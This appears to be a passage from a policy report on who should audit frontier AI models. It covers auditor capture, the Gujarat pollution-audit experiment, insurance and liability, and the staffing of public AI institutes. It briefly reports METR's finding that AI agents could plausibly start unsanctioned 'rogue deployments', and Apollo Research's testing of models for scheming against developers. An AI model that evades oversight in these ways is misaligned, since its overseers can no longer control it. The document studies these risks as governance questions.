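ASPIRE is a useful list of ways scrutiny can fail, but it does not rank them. Most academics are independent but have no access, while a developer's own staff have excellent access but no independence. Raji and colleagues suspect that these features depend on each other, so better access may improve an audit only if the auditor is also independent. If so, giving more data to a consultant hired by the developer would achieve little.

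### Choice of subject, range of questions and publication

The strongest evidence for letting outsiders choose what to test comes from facial recognition. Before *Gender Shades*, NIST had tested these systems regularly for years without comparing results across demographic groups, although it had the expertise and access to do so. When it did compare them, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times as likely as white men to be misidentified.

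Researchers who are independent of developers and the state still usually need someone to pay for their work, and whoever pays influences what they study. They may depend on a foundation, a university or an editor. But because these backers have different interests, they are less likely to all overlook the same problem.

Outsiders as a group should also ask a greater variety of questions than a single agency or licensed verifier, though in practice audits have been less varied than this suggests. In the 2022 survey, the four most common methods were all statistical checks of data and accuracy. About 41% of auditors thought it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two could link to an audit that had done so. These figures include in-house and hired auditors, so they do not show that independent groups' audits are equally narrow. They do suggest that more varied audits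 need funding, because collecting statistics costs less than conducting interviews.

Publication is probably the outsiders' clearest advantage. Half of the third-party auditors in the survey said they always disclosed their results, and every leading auditor named by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. A journalist who took part described sending the method, data and code to the audited company, which then had every reason to look for mistakes. Secret audits lack this check. Raji and colleagues cite a study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' factory labour inspections, which had missed several major violations and which outsiders could not verify because the reports were confidential.

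Testers who publish a result cannot control how companies use it. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it was 100% accurate for all demographic groups under a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not address legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs. Publication also does not guarantee that a company will fix a problem, but repeated outside audits can reveal when a company has broken a promise to do so, as they did when Facebook continued to discriminate in job and housing advertisements after announcing that it would stop.

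### Legal threats and safe harbours

Outside researchers can face legal pressure before they have found anything. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its political advertising. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil-society organisations that had scrutinised it.

The journalist in the 2022 survey called the law the biggest barrier to outside audits in the United States. Researchers often collect data from websites automatically, which can break a site's terms of service, and some companies argued that this also broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. In 2020 a federal court ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination did not violate the act, but courts were divided, and in 2022 the journalist said researchers still faced the legal threat.

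Anderljung and colleagues recommend a "safe harbour", a rule that protects researchers who act in good faith from liability and retaliation. They expect that testers without one would keep to safe checklists instead of exploring. Raji and colleagues would let professional standards define the protection. A researcher who sold a company's secrets to a competitor or handled its data carelessly would lose their credentials.

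Good faith is harder to recognise in tests of language models. A researcher trying to get past a chatbot's safeguards sends much the same requests as a criminal, so the developer may close the account before learning who owns it. A safe harbour against lawsuits would not necessarily reopen the account. Researchers would also need a way to register a test in advance, or a right to keep their access during an independent review. Even then, they could test only models that were already on sale.

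Legal protection would not make outside testing complete. Academics have no duty to examine every new model, and repeated routine tests are difficult to publish. Researchers tend to study famous products, so a less prominent developer with worse safeguards may attract no attention. Licensed verifiers and government agencies can be required to examine every new model. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, accordingly treats research and civil-society audits as one type alongside official inspection and certification.

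### METR and Apollo Research

METR and Apollo Research have staff who work full-time on frontier models, and developers give them access to models that the public cannot use. Apollo specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers. Both organisations choose what to study and need no licence, but they depend on invitations from the companies they examine.

These testers fund their work in different ways. METR takes no fees from AI companies and relies on donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AISI. It no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. In an earlier forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's Beth Barnes had been open to such gifts within limits. Barnes also explained that METR has to compete with those companies for staff, whose pay was rising very quickly.

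Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, but refuses any payment that depends on the result (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It began with philanthropic support, including a grant of almost $2.2 million (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research general support*). In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated public mission. Apollo Research (2026) announced that it had raised money from investors and would build products, starting with tools to monitor AI coding agents. It reserved a board seat for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

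Apollo plans to seek customers among frontier AI companies, so it might have to give a bad report to a developer that it hopes will buy its software. METR does not have this conflict. Raji and colleagues' oversight board could forbid this combination of services. Apollo said it made the change because it could not meet the demand for its work as a non-profit. That may be true, but the argument is weakened by METR's success in raising commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, as reported in its *Updates*.

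A few organisations now have plenty of money, but it comes from a small circle of donors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, leaving about two outside evaluations per card. The same few outside groups appeared repeatedly, and their funding was much more concentrated than chance would explain. According to Epoch AI's *Support us*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave that research group $22.7 million in October 2026. If a donor of that size changed its priorities, several testers could shrink at once.

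### The price of an invitation

METR's terms have improved since it tested GPT-4. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. None of the companies had the right to approve the final report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. The report shows that invited testers can publish conclusions the companies would not have chosen.

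However, until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the project without the public learning of it. A company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to leave. METR also admitted that it needed good relations with the companies and that this affected its judgement. It was slow to challenge redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing these compromises. But readers cannot learn from such a report which of the four companies is the most careless.

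Which models get tested also depends on which developers invite testers. The reviews and tests of individual companies that METR announced in its updates between January and November 2026 all concerned Anthropic or OpenAI, which are important developers but also the ones that asked. In November, Apollo Research reported on a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. That should reveal far more than a week with a finished model, but it takes up so much of a small organisation's staff that it could not do the same for every developer.

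### Weapons and discrimination

Open research can do only part of the work of testing whether a model could help someone make dangerous weapons. Checking whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work takes knowledge that, according to Anderljung and colleagues, may be limited to a few government specialists. A university that published the full test would also publish the answers most useful to someone making a weapon. Small organisations also attract attackers. In 2026 thieves stole one of METR's keys to public models, and someone later probed its systems, though METR believes no one reached anything sensitive.

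Outsiders can still test the safeguards. Once Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, any academic could have tried the techniques that American officials used against it. A researcher can measure how often a model answers requests it should refuse, report the rate publicly and send the dangerous answers only to the developer and a government agency. Some non-profits can go further in private. RAND, which received funding alongside METR in 2024, focuses its evaluations mainly on misuse, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). But a government body should judge the most dangerous answers.

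A security agency is a poor choice for testing whether models discriminate. The work needs no secret information, since a researcher with an ordinary account can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare its recommendations. A security agency also has little reason to do it. If even NIST overlooked racial differences in its own facial recognition tests, an agency whose task is to stop hackers will probably give them less attention. A rejected applicant also needs published evidence to bring a case, and security agencies do not usually publish their findings.

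Other parts of government are better suited to test for discrimination. The US Justice Department and the housing department have done so for decades. An outsider can test the model but usually cannot see how a company uses its recommendations, while these departments can demand records from an employer or landlord.

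## Who pays, who chooses, and the risk of capture

A competent tester with full access to a model can still reach the conclusion that suits somebody else. Testers have a conflict of interest when something, such as a fee or the hope of a job, gives them a reason to prefer one result over another, even if they are honest. This may lead to capture, in which an overseer's judgement shifts to favour those it oversees or those who control its budget.

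The classic theory of capture is about government agencies. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of people who each have a little at stake. Capture can also happen without lobbying. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of factory inspections, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) suggest that inspectors who keep returning to the same factory may come to see its problems as the managers do.

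For frontier models, there are four main routes to capture:

- **Payment:** the developer pays the tester, perhaps for other services as well.
- **Choice:** the developer decides who tests its model and can replace a tester it dislikes.
- **Information:** the tester needs the developer's models, records and explanations, so it may be misled or afraid to give offence.
- **Political control:** ministers or officials set the tester's budget, appoint its head or define its task.

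The risk of capture comes mostly from payment and selection for private auditors, and from political control for public agencies. Both also depend on the developer for information. Removing one source of influence can leave another in place. For instance, if a public fund paid the auditor but the developer still chose it, an auditor who wanted more work would need to please the developer.

### Why a private auditor might be lenient

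When developers choose and pay their auditors, strict auditors tend to lose clients to lenient ones, so audits can become less strict over time even if no auditor lies outright. Respondents to a US government consultation had the same worry about AI auditors, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024).

Some developers want to know about dangerous flaws before a release, and a report from a strict auditor may impress customers more than one from a lenient auditor. The threat of losing a licence should also discourage leniency, but only if the government is likely enough to catch it.

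Suppose a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year, and there is a 30% chance that it will dismiss the auditor after a harsh report. Over three years, a harsh report puts at risk an average of

0.3 × $5 million × 3 = $4.5 million.

If the auditor's licence is worth $30 million, leniency pays unless it brings a chance of losing the licence above 4.5/30, or 15%.

If the government rechecks one audit in five, notices undue leniency half the time and then always revokes the licence, an auditor has only a 10% chance of losing its licence for a lenient audit, which is too low to deter leniency. Rechecking two audits in five would raise the chance to 20%, which is enough. Alternatively, the government could stop developers from dismissing their auditors. An auditor would then lose nothing by being harsh, so even a small chance of losing its licence would deter leniency.

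These numbers are invented, and they count the whole fee as profit. They also leave out professional pride, which favours honesty, and the risk that a harsh report scares away other clients, which favours leniency. The underlying argument comes from Gary Becker and George Stigler, who wrote in 1974 that overseers with more to lose will be more honest, as long as somebody supervises them.

### The Gujarat experiment

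The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with factories' actual emissions. In 1996 the state's High Court required private audits of factories likely to pollute heavily, because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

The court also required auditors to hold a certificate from the Gujarat Pollution Control Board and renew it every two years. An audit firm could examine the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even with this form of licensing already in place, everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable, and the board gave most reports only a cursory review.

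Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system on 473 factories, mostly in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 of these for the new system in 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
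- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

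Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories in the old system, whose auditors did not expect these visits. Those auditors had reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the colleges found that 59% did. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

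| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Auditors' readings for all pollutants that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

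Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen them, so better auditors alone do not explain the improvement. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies mainly on licensing, because checking auditors' qualifications and character in advance will not be enough if bad incentives lead good auditors to behave badly.

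Factories also polluted less when their auditors were more honest. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because water pollution fell by 0.30. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports that the reform cut air and water pollutants by 28%, which overstates the evidence on air.

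The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the board rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when emissions exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when they were over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where the state was likely to punish them severely.

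The experiment tested all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that it helped. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a bribe if there were no backchecks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

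Gujarat's board approved the reforms in 2012 and, after the court agreed, introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. By 2019 it had not introduced the on-site backchecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests that the cause may have been a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The statewide system may therefore work less well than the one in the experiment.

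A lenient audit of a frontier model would probably differ from those in Gujarat, where auditors invented numbers, because a verifier could choose an easy test and report the result truthfully. A second tester that repeated the test would get the same result. Backchecks would still help, but the second tester would need to be free to design its own attacks and judge whether the verifier's test was hard enough.

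### Factory inspectors

Weaker evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. Many international brands require their suppliers to meet standards on issues such as child labour and fire safety, and hire private firms to inspect the factories. Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits that one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did. The analysis mainly compares audits of the same factory, which rules out lasting differences between factories as the explanation. The researchers did not assign payment at random. The brand usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that its decision did not depend on the factory's record. Nobody repeated the inspections, so a low count could mean that there were fewer violations or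 that the inspectors missed some.

Inspectors also reported fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the factory before. Pooled fees would not solve this, because familiarity can affect an inspector no matter who pays. More experienced and better-trained teams reported more violations, as did teams with at least one woman. So a brand that wants to find problems should send experienced inspectors who are new to the factory.

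When auditors miss a violation, people can die. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows that violated the standard.

### Credit raters and Boeing

Clark and Hadfield's two examples of failed regulation, the credit rating agencies and the Boeing 737 MAX, went wrong in different ways.

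Bond issuers pay agencies such as Moody's to rate how safe their bonds are. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest rating, triple-A, to huge numbers of securities based on risky American mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating.

Honest mistakes explain part of this, since the agencies badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests also mattered. In one, an agency's monitoring staff judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings staff, so the agency had better information than its ratings reflected. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed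 more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

The state made this worse by bringing the rating agencies customers while doing little to make them careful. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) officially recognised certain agencies, and many financial rules relied on their ratings. But the SEC had little power to supervise them until Congress passed a law in 2006, and even that law barred it from regulating their methods. Both the private incentives and the weak public supervision were at fault. A licence for AI auditors could fail in the same way if developers had to buy audits that the government seldom checked.

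The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had legally delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. In effect, the developer was testing its own product with public authority, and there was no independent auditor to capture. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, an automatic control system called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor.

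Two Boeing pilots also deceived the FAA about MCAS, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. Boeing had extended MCAS to work at lower speeds, but the FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know this and left MCAS out of a key report. Pilots' manuals and training materials then left it out too.

The main institutional failure was weak public supervision. The FAA had the power to examine MCAS closely but relied too much on what Boeing told it. This is weak evidence about whether independent licensed auditors would be lenient, but every tester that depends on a developer's information faces a similar risk. A developer can also change a model after an outsider has tested it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, though OpenAI disclosed this publicly.

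### Capture of public testers

Public agencies can be captured too. The people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that build them, so a testing agency has to recruit from those companies, and many of its staff may hope to return. A government engineer who expects to apply to a developer next year has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor who wants to keep a client. The government could make staff wait a year or two after they leave before joining a developer, but fewer engineers would take the government job.

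The British and American institutes also rely on developers' goodwill for access to the next model. A legal right to test models would remove most of the pressure this creates, but evaluators' familiarity with developers would remain a problem. Short and colleagues cite research showing that government inspectors who have long relationships with companies tend to give them the benefit of the doubt and impose milder penalties.

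Political control is the only route to capture that is stronger for public testers than for private ones. Gujarat turned to private auditors after farmers went to court over the state's failure to stop industrial waste from flowing into an irrigation canal. According to 3ie, the state government's emphasis on economic growth encouraged polluting industries to expand so fast that the regulator could not keep up. Governments that want a strong AI industry could put similar pressure on a testing agency without asking it to falsify a result.

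Ministers can change an agency's mission openly. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. An elected government is entitled to decide which risks its staff study, so such a change need not be capture. It would be capture if the government dropped a subject because developers found the results embarrassing, or told the testers what to conclude. Outsiders can find it hard to tell a genuine change of priorities from a favour to the industry.

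US agencies may also have become easier to influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will make independent agencies less able to provide neutral technical oversight. One, *Loper Bright*, ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. Another, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission.

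A minister who pressures the only testing agency can affect the tests of every developer's models at once, whereas a developer that pressures its auditor affects the tests of its own models. But a public tester doesn't need to please each developer to stay in business. The evidence from Gujarat and the factories shows how strongly commercial incentives can distort private audits, but it doesn't show that a public agency would do better.

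### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and rotation

The main remedies affect different routes to capture, and all of them leave some problems unsolved.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | The developer cannot choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one | Dependence on the developer's information, and possible pressure on whoever assigns the auditors |
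| Pooled fees | The developer does not pay its auditor directly | The developer's choice of auditor, unless somebody else assigns it |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to become familiar with a developer, and less future income from it to protect | The developer's choice of the next auditor |
| Liability for auditors | A careless audit can cost the auditor money | Damages larger than the auditor can pay |
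| Compulsory insurance for developers | An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | Harm above the insured amount, and the developer's choice of insurer |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect pooled fees from the industry and decide who audits each developer. This is close to the Gujarat system, and it addresses both how auditors are paid and who chooses them. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, verifiers are checked for ties to the industry, but developers choose them.

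The proposal has two weaknesses. The fee scheme would be voluntary, and developers that expected bad reports would have the strongest reasons to stay out. Joining would have to be compulsory, or the government would have to offer something valuable in return. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could be subject to the same political influence that the federation expects to weaken other agencies. Assigning auditors at random would help, because officials could not send a friendly auditor to a favoured company. In Gujarat, software makes the random assignments, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose.

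Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would pay only assessors with a record in red-teaming and good security. This arrangement would reduce political control, but if contributions were voluntary, a group of unhappy developers could stop paying.

In August 2025, India extended part of Gujarat's approach nationwide through new rules for environmental audits. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that auditors will be assigned at random and may not take projects where they have financial, professional or family ties. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will also need pooled fees and repeat audits by the regulator. Law and Other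 Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* adds that gaps in transparency and jurisdiction could undermine the auditors' credibility. The rules are too new to show whether random assignment works on a national scale.

Rotation is easier to introduce but probably weaker by itself. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because a factory could choose another lenient auditor. Three former heads of the SEC recommended mandatory rotation of company auditors before the 2002 accounting reforms, but Congress did not adopt it.

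One drawback of rotation is that a new auditor needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment longer than a year may be better for complex clients. A frontier developer could, for example, be assigned a verifier for a non-renewable three-year term. The verifier would have time to understand the developer's systems and no reason to seek reappointment. It might still hope to sell the developer other services afterwards, so the rules would also need to forbid such sales.

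### Liability and compulsory insurance

A government could also make auditors liable for damages when their mistakes cause harm. In the earlier calculation, an auditor that risked damages as well as its $30 million licence would have more reason to be strict. But a small company can't pay more than it owns, so once a possible disaster is large enough to bankrupt an auditor, one ten times worse would cost it no more. The FRONTIER Act instead largely protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes.

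The Institute for Law & AI proposed in 2026 that developers should have to buy liability insurance instead of hiring licensed verifiers. An insurer would have a reason to examine the developer carefully, because it would have to pay out of its own capital if it underestimated the danger, while an ordinary auditor risks its reputation and perhaps its licence. The insurer could charge more for a risky model, require better safeguards or refuse cover.

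This improves incentives, but the developer would still choose and pay its overseer. An insurer that asked few questions and charged little could attract clients, and if disasters were rare, it might make a profit for years before anyone discovered the mistake. Insurance also works only if the law makes the developer liable for the harm and victims can prove their case. In an article published by the institute (LawAI), an employee of an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers will reduce harm or merely help their clients avoid liability through legal manoeuvres, both of which can lower a company's insurance claims.

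Insurers would also have to measure risks they know little about. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how they govern those models or whether their claimed safety measures exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still never developed good ways to verify customers' security. A law could require frontier developers to open their records to insurers, but the insurers would then need much the same technical staff as a licensed verifier. They might end up hiring the same testing companies, though those companies would at least have a client who loses money if they miss a danger.

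The most serious weakness is the limit on what an insurer will pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. If a new safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve the risk, society would save $50 million a year on average, but the insurer would save only $500,000 and so would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard.

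Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which, if a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe it had caused, its competitors would jointly cover the remaining damages, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give developers a reason to watch each other, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do. However, the suggested formula might estimate riskiness from measures such as computing power and revenue, so a developer that tested its models carefully could owe as much as a careless one of the same size.

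Another response is to replace private insurers with the government. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme in which the state would charge developers of models above a certain size for the risk and cover the damages from disasters. The government could set the charges to encourage safety without depending on insurers. It can pay much larger claims than any private company, but it would still have to measure the risk, and developers would lobby for lower charges. Trout accepts that the financial argument for such a programme fails for existential risks, because a government could not pay for those either.

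## Expertise, number of tests and cost

Supporters of private auditors say that private firms can hire experts whom governments cannot, an argument that was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. They also say that private firms can grow as demand for tests grows, which is true, but mostly for tests of products built on frontier models rather than of the models themselves. Their third argument is that the industry, rather than the taxpayer, will pay for private auditors, but a government can also charge developers for testing.

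### Hiring the experts

Britain is a counterexample to Hadfield and Clark's premise that public agencies cannot easily hire AI engineers. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in spring 2024, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. By June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. In a job advertisement, *Director AISI*, the institute describes this technical team as the largest in any government working on AI safety and security. Several of AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, according to its website.

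The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays its technical staff on a special scale. According to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers and engineers, a "technical allowance" on top of base salary makes up 40% to 50% of their salary. Without it, even the most senior people on the scale would earn about £75,000. AISI's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offers the institute's top scientist far more than the government offers the director, although the two lead the institute as equals. Pay at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, is an example of what a publicly funded body may offer without such an arrangement.

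| Post advertised | Salary |
|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute researcher, with high-level security clearance | £45,505–51,465 |
| AISI technical staff, from junior to senior | £65,000–145,000 |
| AISI director | £100,000–162,500 |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–240,000 |

AISI pays less than the private sector, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It competes for staff partly by offering things that money can't easily buy, such as access to several developers' models before release and direct contact with the prime minister's office. A private auditor could offer the first if the law gave it access, but probably not the second.

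AISI also needed an exception to the normal hiring rules. British law generally requires the civil service to recruit through fair and open competition, which is slow, while leading AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission, which enforces the rules, let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition. AISI had to keep to agreed limits on the type of role and give candidates technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored the results, allowed more exceptions and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

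AISI therefore shows that a state can hire such people, but not that it can do so easily under its ordinary rules. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, the Civil Service Commission writes that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in AI. The Commission's exceptions are also time-limited, so a team that relies on them may find it harder to keep people than to attract them.

The American experience is much less encouraging. CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), that is about an eighth of AISI's budget. It would support about 25 people at AISI's average spending per employee. The government hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director resigned after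 a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Other staff have also left, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

The United States has most of the leading developers and far more AI engineers than Britain, so a shortage of talent does not explain this. The government has chosen to spend little and has not kept the leadership stable. Congress could help with both. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding. A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to pass the bill and then provide the money.

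When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff. That total was similar to AISI's, but it included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has to enforce the AI Act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI. Most of them have no frontier developer at home and so have fewer experienced engineers to recruit. Other rich governments could probably repeat AISI's success if they paid unusually high salaries and bent their hiring rules, but there are few signs so far that many will.

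Private evaluators can have more money than a public agency. In six months of 2026, METR raised commitments worth about seven times CAISI's annual budget. But METR also has trouble matching developers' pay, and licensing would not create new experts. If a government licensed five auditors and each needed 50 technical staff, they would have to find 250 people, more than twice as many as AISI has. In the first few years, the auditors would have to hire most of them from developers, public agencies and each other. Good pay might eventually draw more engineers into the field, as Hadfield and Clark expect, but higher pay at public agencies would have the same effect.

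### How many tests there are

The claim that private auditors can grow with demand is strongest for downstream products, the many applications that other companies build on frontier models. Miriam Vogel of the non-profit EqualAI points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that most people encounter AI through a bank, a social media platform or some other company that uses it. No government agency could test every such product. Private firms are already growing to meet this demand. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put employment in Britain's AI assurance industry at 12,500 jobs, about 60 times AISI's staff.

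However, this has little bearing on who should test frontier models. Someone who checks whether a bank's chatbot gives accurate mortgage advice needs to know about banking, but will rarely need to know whether the underlying model can help make a pathogen. There are also just a handful of frontier developers, and together they probably release only dozens of significant models each year.

To see how much work that is, suppose six developers each release five significant models a year. A thorough test takes five people three weeks in each of four areas, such as biology and hacking, or 60 person-weeks per model. Thirty models would need

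30 × 60 = 1,800 person-weeks,

which is a year's work for about 40 people. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a team of AISI's size could test every frontier model and still have people left for research.

The harder problem is that developers don't release models evenly through the year. If eight of the 30 came out in the same month, testers would have about four weeks to do 480 person-weeks of work, which would take 120 people instead of 40. A government that hired for the busiest month would have idle testers the rest of the year. Private firms that also do other work have an advantage, because they can move staff between clients. This helps more with general engineering than with specialised subjects, since a banking consultant can't do a virologist's work.

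Testers can also save time by starting with cheap tests. In its first year, AISI planned to use three levels of testing, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes:

| Level | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated tests across many areas | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with quality checks and a report |
| Standard | Add manual work, new attacks on safeguards and some expert red-teaming | 1–2 weeks |
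| Elevated | Add full expert red-teaming, and sometimes experiments on how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Testers would move to the next level only after a worrying or surprising result, so most models would never need the full 60 person-weeks. A light test could miss a problem, and then nobody would look further. AISI described the light tests as low in accuracy and considered it an open question how well they predict the results of deeper ones.

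### A market with six customers

The small number of developers makes state testing feasible, but it also makes a competitive market of auditors difficult. Suppose six developers share three auditors, with two clients per auditor. If the clients pay equal fees, each supplies half of its auditor's income. An auditor that loses one client might have to dismiss half its staff, so it will find it hard to be strict with either.

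Financial auditing has a rule to limit an audit firm's dependence on one client's fees. Under the international code of ethics for accountants, if a listed company or other public-interest client accounts for more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm has to disclose this and consider having an outside accountant review its work. After five such years, it must normally give up the client.

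If a law turned the 15% into a strict limit for AI auditors, an auditor with no other business would need at least

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7,

or seven clients of equal size. That is one more than exist in the example. Even a single auditor with all six developers as clients would break the limit, because each would supply 16.7% of its income. Three auditors that shared no clients would need 21 developers between them. Equal fees are also the best case, since a market with one or two very large developers would need even more clients.

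The limit is easier to meet if the auditor has other income. Let F be the fee that each of its two developers pays and X its income from everything else. To keep each developer at or below 15%, the auditor needs

F / (2F + X) ≤ 0.15, so X ≥ 4.67F.

With a fee of $5 million, the firm would need at least $23 million from other work, so auditing frontier developers could make up no more than 30% of its business. A large accounting or cybersecurity firm could easily meet this limit, but would have to build expertise in frontier models. A specialist tester has the expertise but would need many other customers, perhaps companies that build products using frontier models. Selling other services to the same developers would not help, because the accountants' rule counts all the fees a client pays.

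A market with few auditors also makes it harder for developers to replace a strict one. If the law requires an audit and there are only three auditors, a developer cannot easily dismiss one while the other two are fully booked. But this protection disappears once a new auditor enters the market and needs its first client, and supporters of competition want new auditors.

Assigned auditors and pooled fees would deal with the problem more directly. Under the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, an auditor with only two clients would not have to fear that either would switch to another auditor. Auditors would compete for the clearinghouse's approval instead of for clients. This could still reward better methods, but only if officials could recognise them, so the arrangement would lose much of what distinguishes a private market from a public programme that hires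 contractors.

### What a test costs and who pays

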